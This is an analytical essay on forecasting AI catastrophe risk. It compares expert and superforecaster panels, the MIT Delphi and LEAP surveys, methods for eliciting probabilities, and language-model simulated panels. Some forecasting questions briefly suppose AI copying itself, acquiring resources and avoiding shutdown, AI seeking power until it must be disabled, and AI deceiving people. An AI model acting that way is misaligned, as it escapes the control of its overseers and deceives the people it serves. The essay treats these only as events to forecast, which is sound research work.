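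Despite their different headline figures, the two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant said 88%. But the sceptics' median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

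The median sceptic gave AI a 30% chance of doing severe harm within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave it 40%. The institute takes this as evidence that much of the disagreement is about timing. That may be right, but the question also covered a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population and a fall in well-being to very low levels. Because the time limit and the definition of harm changed together, we can't tell from these figures which change brought the two sides closer.

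The main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A "no" would reassure the concerned group, because it would mean that AI had improved for years without becoming dangerous in this way.

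Neither the near-term economic effects of AI nor progress in many of its abilities was a strong crux. This helps explain why the 2025 scores settled so little. The AI questions resolved by then were about progress on benchmarks, and people who expect AI to win mathematics medals soon can still disagree completely about whether it will kill everyone.

### How far an answer should move a forecast

To compare possible cruxes, the analyst needs a measure of how much each is worth. The value of information can be defined as the expected change in the target probability. If U is the target event, such as extinction, and c is the nearer event, then

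value = P(c) × |P(U | c) − P(U)| + P(not c) × |P(U | not c) − P(U)|.

Suppose someone gives the target a 5% chance and is considering two questions:

- Question A has a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would move the target to 15% and a "no" would move it to 2.5%. The expected change is 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 2.5 = 4 percentage points.
- Question B has a 1% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would move the target to 50% and a "no" would move it to about 4.5%. The expected change is 0.01 × 45 + 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.9 percentage points.

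Question B could change the person's estimate more, but they will almost certainly learn very little from it. For both questions, the "yes" and the "no" contribute equally to the total. This always happens when the forecasts are consistent, because the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present one. The analyst can therefore ask only for P(c) and P(U | c), and double the "yes" contribution.

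McCaslin and colleagues use a different version, which divides the expected information gain from active elicitation by the total uncertainty about the target. A score of 100% would mean that the answer removed all of that uncertainty. Question A scores about 10% on this measure and question B about 4%, so A's advantage shrinks from more than fourfold to less than threefold. The measure gives more credit to answers that are unlikely but would change the estimate a lot. Dividing by the total uncertainty also allows comparison between people with very different initial estimates. The estimate of someone who starts at 0.1% can't change by more than about 0.2 percentage points on average, even if they will learn the truth.

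A short-run question can be valuable to both sides without bringing their long-run forecasts closer together. If two people agree on how likely an event is, learning whether it happened can't be expected to narrow the gap between their long-run forecasts, because each person expects their forecast to stay the same on average. The gap can be expected to narrow only if they disagree beforehand about how likely the event is.

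For example, suppose Ana gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and Ben gives it 1%. Ana thinks a warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing, and would move to 30% if it appeared and 10% if it didn't. Ben gives the sign a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it appeared and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between their forecasts would be 24.5 points if the sign appeared and 9.5 if it didn't. The geometric mean of their odds gives the sign a 25% chance, so the expected gap is about 13 points, down from 19. If Ben also gave the sign a 50% chance, and would move to 1.5% or 0.5%, the gap would be 28.5 or 9.5 points, and the expected gap would still be 19.

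In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. This is discouraging for the search for cruxes, because those indicators, however informative about AI, are unlikely to do much to settle the argument about extinction.

### Conditional trees

In the collaboration, the participants proposed cruxes themselves. McCaslin and colleagues tried a more systematic method with 21 experts and three superforecasters. In interviews of about an hour, each person estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then suggested events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly raise that probability. They chose the best event, estimated the risk of extinction if it happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how the risk changes depending on which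 events happen. Interviewees stood to win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a question ranked among the most valuable.

A team of writers then turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and McCaslin and colleagues used the results to help pick 13 questions for closer study. They asked the same superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of the 13, and 11 concerned experts each answered three or six of them. A later survey covered more questions. Based on the suggested timings, the interviews and main surveys took roughly 100 hours of respondents' time, excluding the time the writers spent.

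These are some of the scores, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about extinction:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, housing or the internet, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to disable a costly AI that has been seeking power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
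| Specialists think an extinction-level pathogen is possible and could be made cheaply, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test, by 2030 (from a forecasting website) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence, by 2040 (from a forecasting website) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those due later, the interview questions were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

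The comparison unduly favours the interviews, because the same eight superforecasters had helped to choose which of the 75 questions went through, while the website questions were chosen for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues also included two questions picked at random from the bottom half of the first round. The superforecasters gave these 0.26% and 0.02%, no higher than the scores of the better website questions. So the method seems to produce some very good questions among many ordinary ones, and the filtering matters as much as the interviews. The experts gave their third-highest score to a website question about parity with human intelligence, though only four of them rated it.

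With so few respondents, one person can determine a question's rank. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to the scenario in which AI shuts people out of banking and voting, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score for the question was 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, which would have put the question well down the list. The question about pathogens had wider support, although nobody's score for it was above 5.2%.

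The table also shows why the two sides struggle to persuade each other. The experts would learn most from whether anyone had built a capable and aligned AI, which the superforecasters thought was weak evidence about extinction. The superforecasters were more interested in concrete harm. The collaboration found the same pattern. An organisation that wanted to reduce the disagreement might need to track both kinds of event, since each would mostly change one side's views.

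All these scores depend on people knowing how they would react to something that hasn't happened. The superforecasters often began by rating extinction together with the nearer event as more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible, and the survey prompted them to correct these answers. Their starting estimates also shifted. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, the group's average estimate of extinction risk rose nearly fourfold, from 0.25% to 0.94%, mainly because two people changed their minds. By comparison, the group expected that learning an extinction-level pathogen would soon be cheap to make would raise its estimate 1.9-fold on average.

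McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again after 2030, to see whether they changed their forecasts as much as they had said they would. The biosecurity surveys give some reason to doubt that they will have, because the second panel's epidemic forecast was no higher than the first's, even though AI had matched the virologists by then.

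## Two expert panels that give very different chances of AI catastrophe

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about extinction, but they answered the same questions. Two more recent panels gave chances of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that differ by a factor of about 70, and their organisers defined "catastrophe" differently.

The higher figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study at MIT and the University of Queensland. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons.

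The lower figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that these experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

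| | MIT Delphi | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Three rounds, September to November 2025 | Monthly surveys; catastrophe questions in May and June 2026 |
| Experts | 272 AI risk specialists in 37 countries | A chosen panel of 339 |
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or a comparable harm to, say, democracy or privacy | Over 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die |
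| Response | 100 points spread over five levels of harm | A probability for each date |
| Figure reported | Mean | Median |

People needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk to join the Delphi. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database and from participants' referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel, about 40%, came through professional networks or a public sign-up form. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons for them, and could revise their own answers. The panel had 272 experts, of whom 214 finished all three rounds.

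Of the 339 experts on LEAP's panel, 277 (82%) answered the second wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists them as 97 researchers at think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

### A million deaths or 800 million

A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so LEAP's threshold is about 800 times higher than the Delphi's in deaths alone. The Delphi also covered nine other kinds of harm, and its organisers told experts to use the highest level reached by any kind of harm. Under the full scale published by MIT FutureTech, a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone, for example by creating a total surveillance state. The experts still gave environmental harm, which includes the energy that data centres use, a 12% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took precautions. It is much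 easier to imagine AI doing $100 billion of environmental damage than killing 800 million people through such damage.

Experts in the Delphi estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years. The question didn't require a single event to cause the harm, so an expert could have added up many small losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that people told the FBI about nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even if AI progresses slowly, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. At that rate, the total would pass $100 billion before 2030 without any one disaster. AI would cause only part of it, but the FBI's figures also leave out most of the world.

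LEAP provides the best evidence on how much the threshold matters, because its experts also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. They also gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives about 15%. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the panel's estimate for roughly the same period about fiftyfold, from 0.3% to 15%.

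This doesn't isolate the effect of the Delphi's threshold, since 50 deaths is far fewer than a million. But the financial threshold is the same, and it is probably the easier one to reach. I expect most of the gap between the panels would disappear if they answered the same question.

The two panels also made different assumptions about precautions. The Delphi experts gave their headline figures assuming that nobody adds any, while the LEAP experts' 0.3% reflects the precautions they expect people to take. When Saeri and colleagues asked the Delphi experts to assume "pragmatic" precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The different assumptions could therefore account for a factor of nearly two in the gap between the panels.

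These distinctions are easy to overlook. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the top result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" under most established risk management frameworks. Saeri and colleagues cite dam safety guidelines to support this, but a limit meant for deaths doesn't obviously apply to financial losses.

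### Who answered, and what the average hides

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers. Suppose a fifth of specialists would give a risk a 30% chance and the rest would give it 2%. The average for the whole field would be 7.6%. If the worried fifth were three times as likely to take part, the panel's average would be 14%. Selection this strong would nearly double the figure, but a 70-fold gap would require something much more extreme.

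The Delphi's experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Specialists may be better informed about their own subject, or may have chosen it because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues didn't test this by asking people outside each field to rate the same risks. LEAP did put its questions to superforecasters and the public, and these outsiders didn't always give lower figures than the experts. The superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% among the experts and 35% among the public.

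Another possible cause is that the Delphi reported means and LEAP reported medians. About 120 people rated dangerous capabilities, and the 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. If 70% of the experts had said 5% and the other 30% had said 60%, the mean would be 21.5% and the standard deviation would be about the same, but the median would be 5%. Other patterns of answers would also fit. Saeri and colleagues have published the data, so anyone can work out the medians.

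Timing is a less likely explanation for the difference. LEAP asked about catastrophe more than six months after the Delphi began. AI had become more capable by then, which should, if anything, have raised LEAP's estimates.

### Five levels and 100 points

The format may have raised the Delphi's figures as well. In O'Hagan's Olympic medals exercise, splitting a category raised its total probability, an effect called partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who studied the effect in 2005, proposed that people start by giving every category an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

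The Delphi's five levels were negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic, so an equal share is 20%. As a simple model, suppose that

stated probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × actual belief,

where w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. An expert who believes that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and has a w of one half would write 10.5%. Splitting the negligible level into two would lower the equal share to about 17%, and the same expert would write about 9%, although nothing about AI had changed.

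The pull towards equal shares could help to explain the many risks with averages near 10%. It can't explain the two highest averages, for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). In this model, the average answer can exceed 20% only if the average belief does too, so the pull would have slightly lowered both figures, though their confidence intervals extend below 20%. The theory also fits poorly with LEAP's median of 0.3%, because a yes-or-no question has two possible answers and should pull people towards 50%. Perhaps the pull is weaker when the form doesn't display the alternatives and ask people to divide points between them.

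Fatigue could have strengthened the effect. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks. For each risk, the survey asked for ten numbers on severity, 14 on the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of organisation or person, and 14 on the vulnerability of different industries. An average expert who answered everything would have entered about 320 numbers. In later rounds, the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved work but also made it easy to leave a careless answer unchanged.

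Partition dependence remains a hypothesis here because Saeri and colleagues gave everyone the same five levels. They could test it by randomly giving some experts a form that combines the three mildest levels into one. If that group's average for "catastrophic" were higher, the format would be part of the explanation.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If either all of them cause a catastrophe or none does, the chance is 10%. With the actual averages, the chance of at least one can't be below 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk.

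Saeri and colleagues caution that they did not ask for this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But the chance of at least one catastrophe can still be high even if the correlation is fairly strong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. Each risk then has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44%.

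This doesn't prove that any expert was inconsistent, since different people rated different risks. Next time, the organisers could check by asking each expert for both the chance of each risk and the chance of any AI catastrophe. An expert who gives eight risks a 10% chance each, but thinks the chance of any AI catastrophe is 5%, has made a mistake and would probably want to correct it.

The minimum of 21.5% is also higher than the 15% that LEAP's experts implied for their smaller disaster. So the threshold may not explain the whole gap, although the Delphi's wider range of harms could explain the rest.

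A similar check works for LEAP's figures. Its experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance if AI progresses slowly and a 1% chance if it progresses rapidly. If those were the only two possibilities, the overall figure of 0.3% would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress. The figures for 2100 are 2%, 10% and 5% overall, which would imply a 38% chance. The two implied chances should match, because both scenarios describe progress up to 2030. But the figures are medians, which don't have to add up, and progress could fall somewhere between the two scenarios, so the mismatch is only a reason to check individual experts' answers.

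### Eliciting very small probabilities

Even if both panels had used LEAP's definition, it would have been hard to tell whether an expert meant 0.3% or 0.03%. In the institute's earlier survey, the public's estimates depended enormously on whether people answered in percentages or odds, although the two versions also showed different examples, so anchoring may explain some of the difference. An expert dividing 100 points in whole numbers can't give an answer between 0% and 1%.

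Mistakes in estimates near zero also tend to raise the average, because nobody can answer less than 0%. If 95 experts say 0.1% and five carelessly write 10%, the mean is 0.6%, six times what nearly everyone believes, while the median is still 0.1%. That is a good reason to report medians for rare events, though the median would also be 0.1% if the five experts had excellent reasons for saying 10%.

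An analyst can instead split a small probability into steps with probabilities large enough to think about. For example, an expert might give a 15% chance to an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths, a 5% chance that such a disaster would kill over a million people, and a 40% chance that a disaster that deadly would kill a tenth of humanity. The product is 0.3%. The errors in the steps multiply, as they do in the cyber risk models, but the answers would show at which steps two experts disagree. The first two answers would also give an estimate of the chance of over a million deaths, a toll close to the Delphi's physical threshold.

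Checking the calibration of such low probabilities takes many questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 0.1% chance and the true rate is 1%, there is still a 5% chance that none of them will happen. Forecasting websites have enough questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions and contracts, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened. The analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, and the forecasts covered periods from hours to years. This is some evidence that crowds can be calibrated, but the questions were very different from estimating the chance that a tenth of humanity will die.

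### How the AI forecasts have fared

LEAP's shorter-term questions have begun to resolve. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by panel member Benjamin Todd, compares a selection of forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
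| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

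Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Victoria Bazir reported that LEAP's experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In a separate survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of that kind.

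Todd chose the examples, and most of them show AI improving faster than expected, so they should not be counted as five independent failures. They are still clearly evidence that the panel expected AI to progress too slowly. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP.

LEAP's conditional forecasts show how much that mistake could matter. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. If the experts became certain of this scenario and kept their conditional forecasts, their estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 would rise from 0.3% to 1%, and by 2050 from 2% to 5%. The 2030 estimate would still be far below the Delphi's figures.

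The institute can also check whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that following the same people over time may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP repeated one of its 2025 questions for the first time in its eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Repeated questions need stable wording that readers interpret correctly. The institute revised its first report after a reader noticed an error about a question that involved predicting other people's judgements, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

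### Whether to give a number at all

Some critics think better surveys would not solve the problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no estimate of the risk of extinction from AI comes from a validated method. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely someone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

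A good theory can make up for missing historical records. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because they understand how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and we usually trust someone's judgement because they have been right about similar questions. So far, the forecasters' track records give no reason to prefer one view of extinction over another.

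Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that governments owe an explanation to people whose freedom they restrict, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, and that "experts said 10%" is a poor explanation if the experts can't justify the number. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and Narayanan advises LEAP and helped write the paper that introduced it. Their argument is weaker against forecasts for the Delphi's lower threshold, since there are at least some records of large financial losses from cybercrime.

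The standard reply, which *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) also makes, is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safety measure would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. On financial grounds alone, the measure is worthwhile if the chance of that loss without it is above 2%. A government that rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody has estimated it.

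I find this a persuasive reason to ask for probabilities, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate. It also suggests a more modest use for them. The government in this example only needs to know whether the chance is above 2%, and it can explain its decision by giving the evidence that it is. It doesn't need to choose between 10% and 20%, because either would justify the measure.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but thinks a single number hides too much. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might go by those sides and put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Lohn would add two other numbers. "Belief", the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. "Plausibility", what remains after subtracting the evidence against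 a star from 1, is 4/6, because two sides are definitely blank.

To judge the chance of a catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). An expert with 25% for C, 75% for N and no ignorance therefore gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with 0.1% for C, 0.3% for N and 99.6% for ignorance. The second expert knows almost nothing, and swapping the 0.1% and 0.3% would change the probability to 75%. A policymaker given a probability of 25% should therefore want to know how much ignorance the expert reported.

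Combining experts' judgements can give very different results, depending on what the experts believe about the remaining possibilities. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both provide some evidence for catastrophe and neither provides any against it. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 4.2% under one common rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. People also have less practice at giving these numbers than at giving probabilities, and it isn't clear how anyone would score them. A government also couldn't use a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% to decide whether to pay for the safety measure.

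Lohn's two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against, would still be worth asking. Some of the Delphi's experts may have put 20 points on catastrophe because they had evidence for it, and others because they had no idea which of the five levels was most likely. Both answers affect the average equally, but only the first gives policymakers a reason to act.

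## Language models in place of the expert panel

The MIT Delphi ran for three months and asked some experts for hundreds of numbers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 study of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years. AI changes too quickly for studies this slow, and a large risk model has more parameters than any panel would agree to estimate. SaferAI put only one of its nine cyberattack scenarios to human experts.

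Some researchers have therefore tried replacing the experts with language models. When Lorenz and Fritz put SaferAI's ransomware questions to a simulated panel, it finished in about 11 minutes. The computing costs were $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

### How a simulated panel works

In Scalable Delphi, one language model plays the whole panel. Separate instructions give each of five "experts" a persona, such as a specialist with ten years' experience defending networks or someone who takes malware apart for an antivirus laboratory. The experts receive the evidence and go through the usual Delphi rounds. The model also acts as the mediator, summarising their estimates and reasons. The panel's answer is the average of the final estimates.

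Giving one model five expert personas is more like asking one expert five times than consulting a panel of five, because the personas affect the estimates less than the choice of model does. When Lorenz and Fritz gave all five experts the same "superforecaster" persona, the panel's estimates on one set of questions changed by an average of 3.0 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.1. The two models' estimates on the same questions differed from each other by at least 7.8 points.

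### Correlation and level

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the simulated experts the other systems' rates and descriptions, and asked them to estimate the missing rate. The benchmarks were BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, which contains 1,507 software flaws. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the estimates and the true rates. A later version reports 0.91 to 0.98 for the same two models.

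The correlation they call a test of calibration only measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the true values. Suppose the four steps of an attack have true success rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and a panel estimates 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though every estimate is twice the true value, and a risk model would multiply those errors together.

Correlation also gives a misleading baseline. On two of the benchmarks, Lorenz and Fritz compared the panel with a simple rule that guesses each system's score by averaging the scores of all the others. Leaving out a high score lowers that average and leaving out a low score raises it, so the rule's guesses always have a correlation of exactly −1 with the actual scores, even when they are close to them. Beating the rule on correlation therefore doesn't show that the panel predicts well.

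The later version of the paper also checks the level of the estimates, and the best guesses did well. The average error on Cybench was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Across the three benchmarks, miscalibration added only 0.006 to a Brier score of about 0.13. The ranges did much worse, containing the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time. They fall short of Lorenz and Fritz's own framework, which requires ranges to contain the truth about as often as their stated confidence level implies.

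The test also leaves out the discussion, since the reported number of model calls is just enough for one round of answers. Filling a gap in a table of scores is also very different from judging how many criminals will adopt a new tool.

Their second test was whether the estimates improved with more evidence. The correlation on Cybench was around zero or below without the names and descriptions, and above 0.85 with them. Part of this gain may come from hints in the descriptions, such as a reference to Claude 4 Opus's "higher success rate". Memory is a less likely explanation, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the Cybench scores without any of this material.

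It is also easier for a simulated panel to revise its forecasts in the right direction than by the right amount. Lorenz and Fritz used a simulated panel to repeat a study in which specialists had forecast how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea, then gave the panel a few years of newer measurements. These were very close to the existing trend, but the panel's median forecast of the rise for 2300 under high warming fell by a fifth, from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz don't say whether the change was the right size, but it looks large for so little new data.

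### Agreement with human experts

In the third test, simulated panels answered the questions from SaferAI's malware pilot, in which two small groups of people had reached different conclusions. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz emphasise that the model was closer to a human panel than the human panels were to each other. This standard is easy to meet, because a panel that always answered halfway between the two groups would be closer to each group than the groups were to each other. GPT-5.1, by contrast, must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B on average.

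SaferAI made its own comparison of simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also varied less and were less uncertain, especially about very capable AI. They sometimes estimated less uplift from a stronger AI than from a weaker one, although they were told that the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could. An analyst can catch this kind of inconsistency without knowing the true answers.

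It would be tempting to correct for this by raising the models' quantities, but the same correction wouldn't suit every model. Lorenz and Fritz asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 the same questions. (Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's report, so the two comparisons are not fully independent.) These are the median final estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task, with their product in the last row:

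| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1 was fairly close to the human experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave a total 13 times as high as theirs. The models' written reasons don't explain the difference. Both mentioned the same limits on growth, including law enforcement and a saturated market, but GPT-5.1 concluded that the number of groups would rise less than threefold, while Claude Opus 4.1 concluded that it would rise about eighteenfold.

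The human panel's answers don't show which model was right, but on another question the models clearly misread what the organisers wanted. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average ransom paid is $550,000. The question was meant to be about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

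Discussion made the mistake worse. The one Claude expert who had understood the question saw that the others' estimates were much lower and cut its own from $575,000 to $275,000. In SaferAI's malware pilot, discussion had apparently corrected the one person who misread a question. The simulated experts seem to be influenced by the group much more than the human experts were. About half of the simulated experts' written reasons cited the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human experts' reasons. That half must include nearly all of the reasons from the second round.

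### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

The most ambitious use of simulated forecasters so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which asks leading models for new forecasts of catastrophic risks every week. Each model searches the web, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models don't play characters or discuss their answers.

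The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of four language models and takes the median of their forecasts. It selects the eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. When the panel launched in September 2026, the four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The table compares the panel's median forecasts for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity with those from LEAP, the institute's human panel.

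| | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The headline figure of 6% is the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two, so both of those must be at least 4.5%. If a new model replaced GPT-6 Astra and gave the same forecast as Opus 5, the headline would fall below 4% even if nothing in the world had changed. The institute also publishes each model's forecasts separately, and anyone following the weekly figures should check those before concluding that the risk has changed.

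AIRO also includes conditional questions. Each model forecasts the top score on the capabilities index in six months' time, then estimates the risks if the score turns out higher or lower than its forecast. For a score at the 75th percentile of the models' forecasts, their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The estimates would presumably rise further for higher scores.

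### How models compare with the best human forecasters

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems.

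In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are a large part of their normal method. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. It also suspects that AI systems rely on prediction markets, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the benchmark's entrants had done worse than the price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten it, so the criticism applies to people too. The worry for safety panels is that there is usually no market price to rely on.

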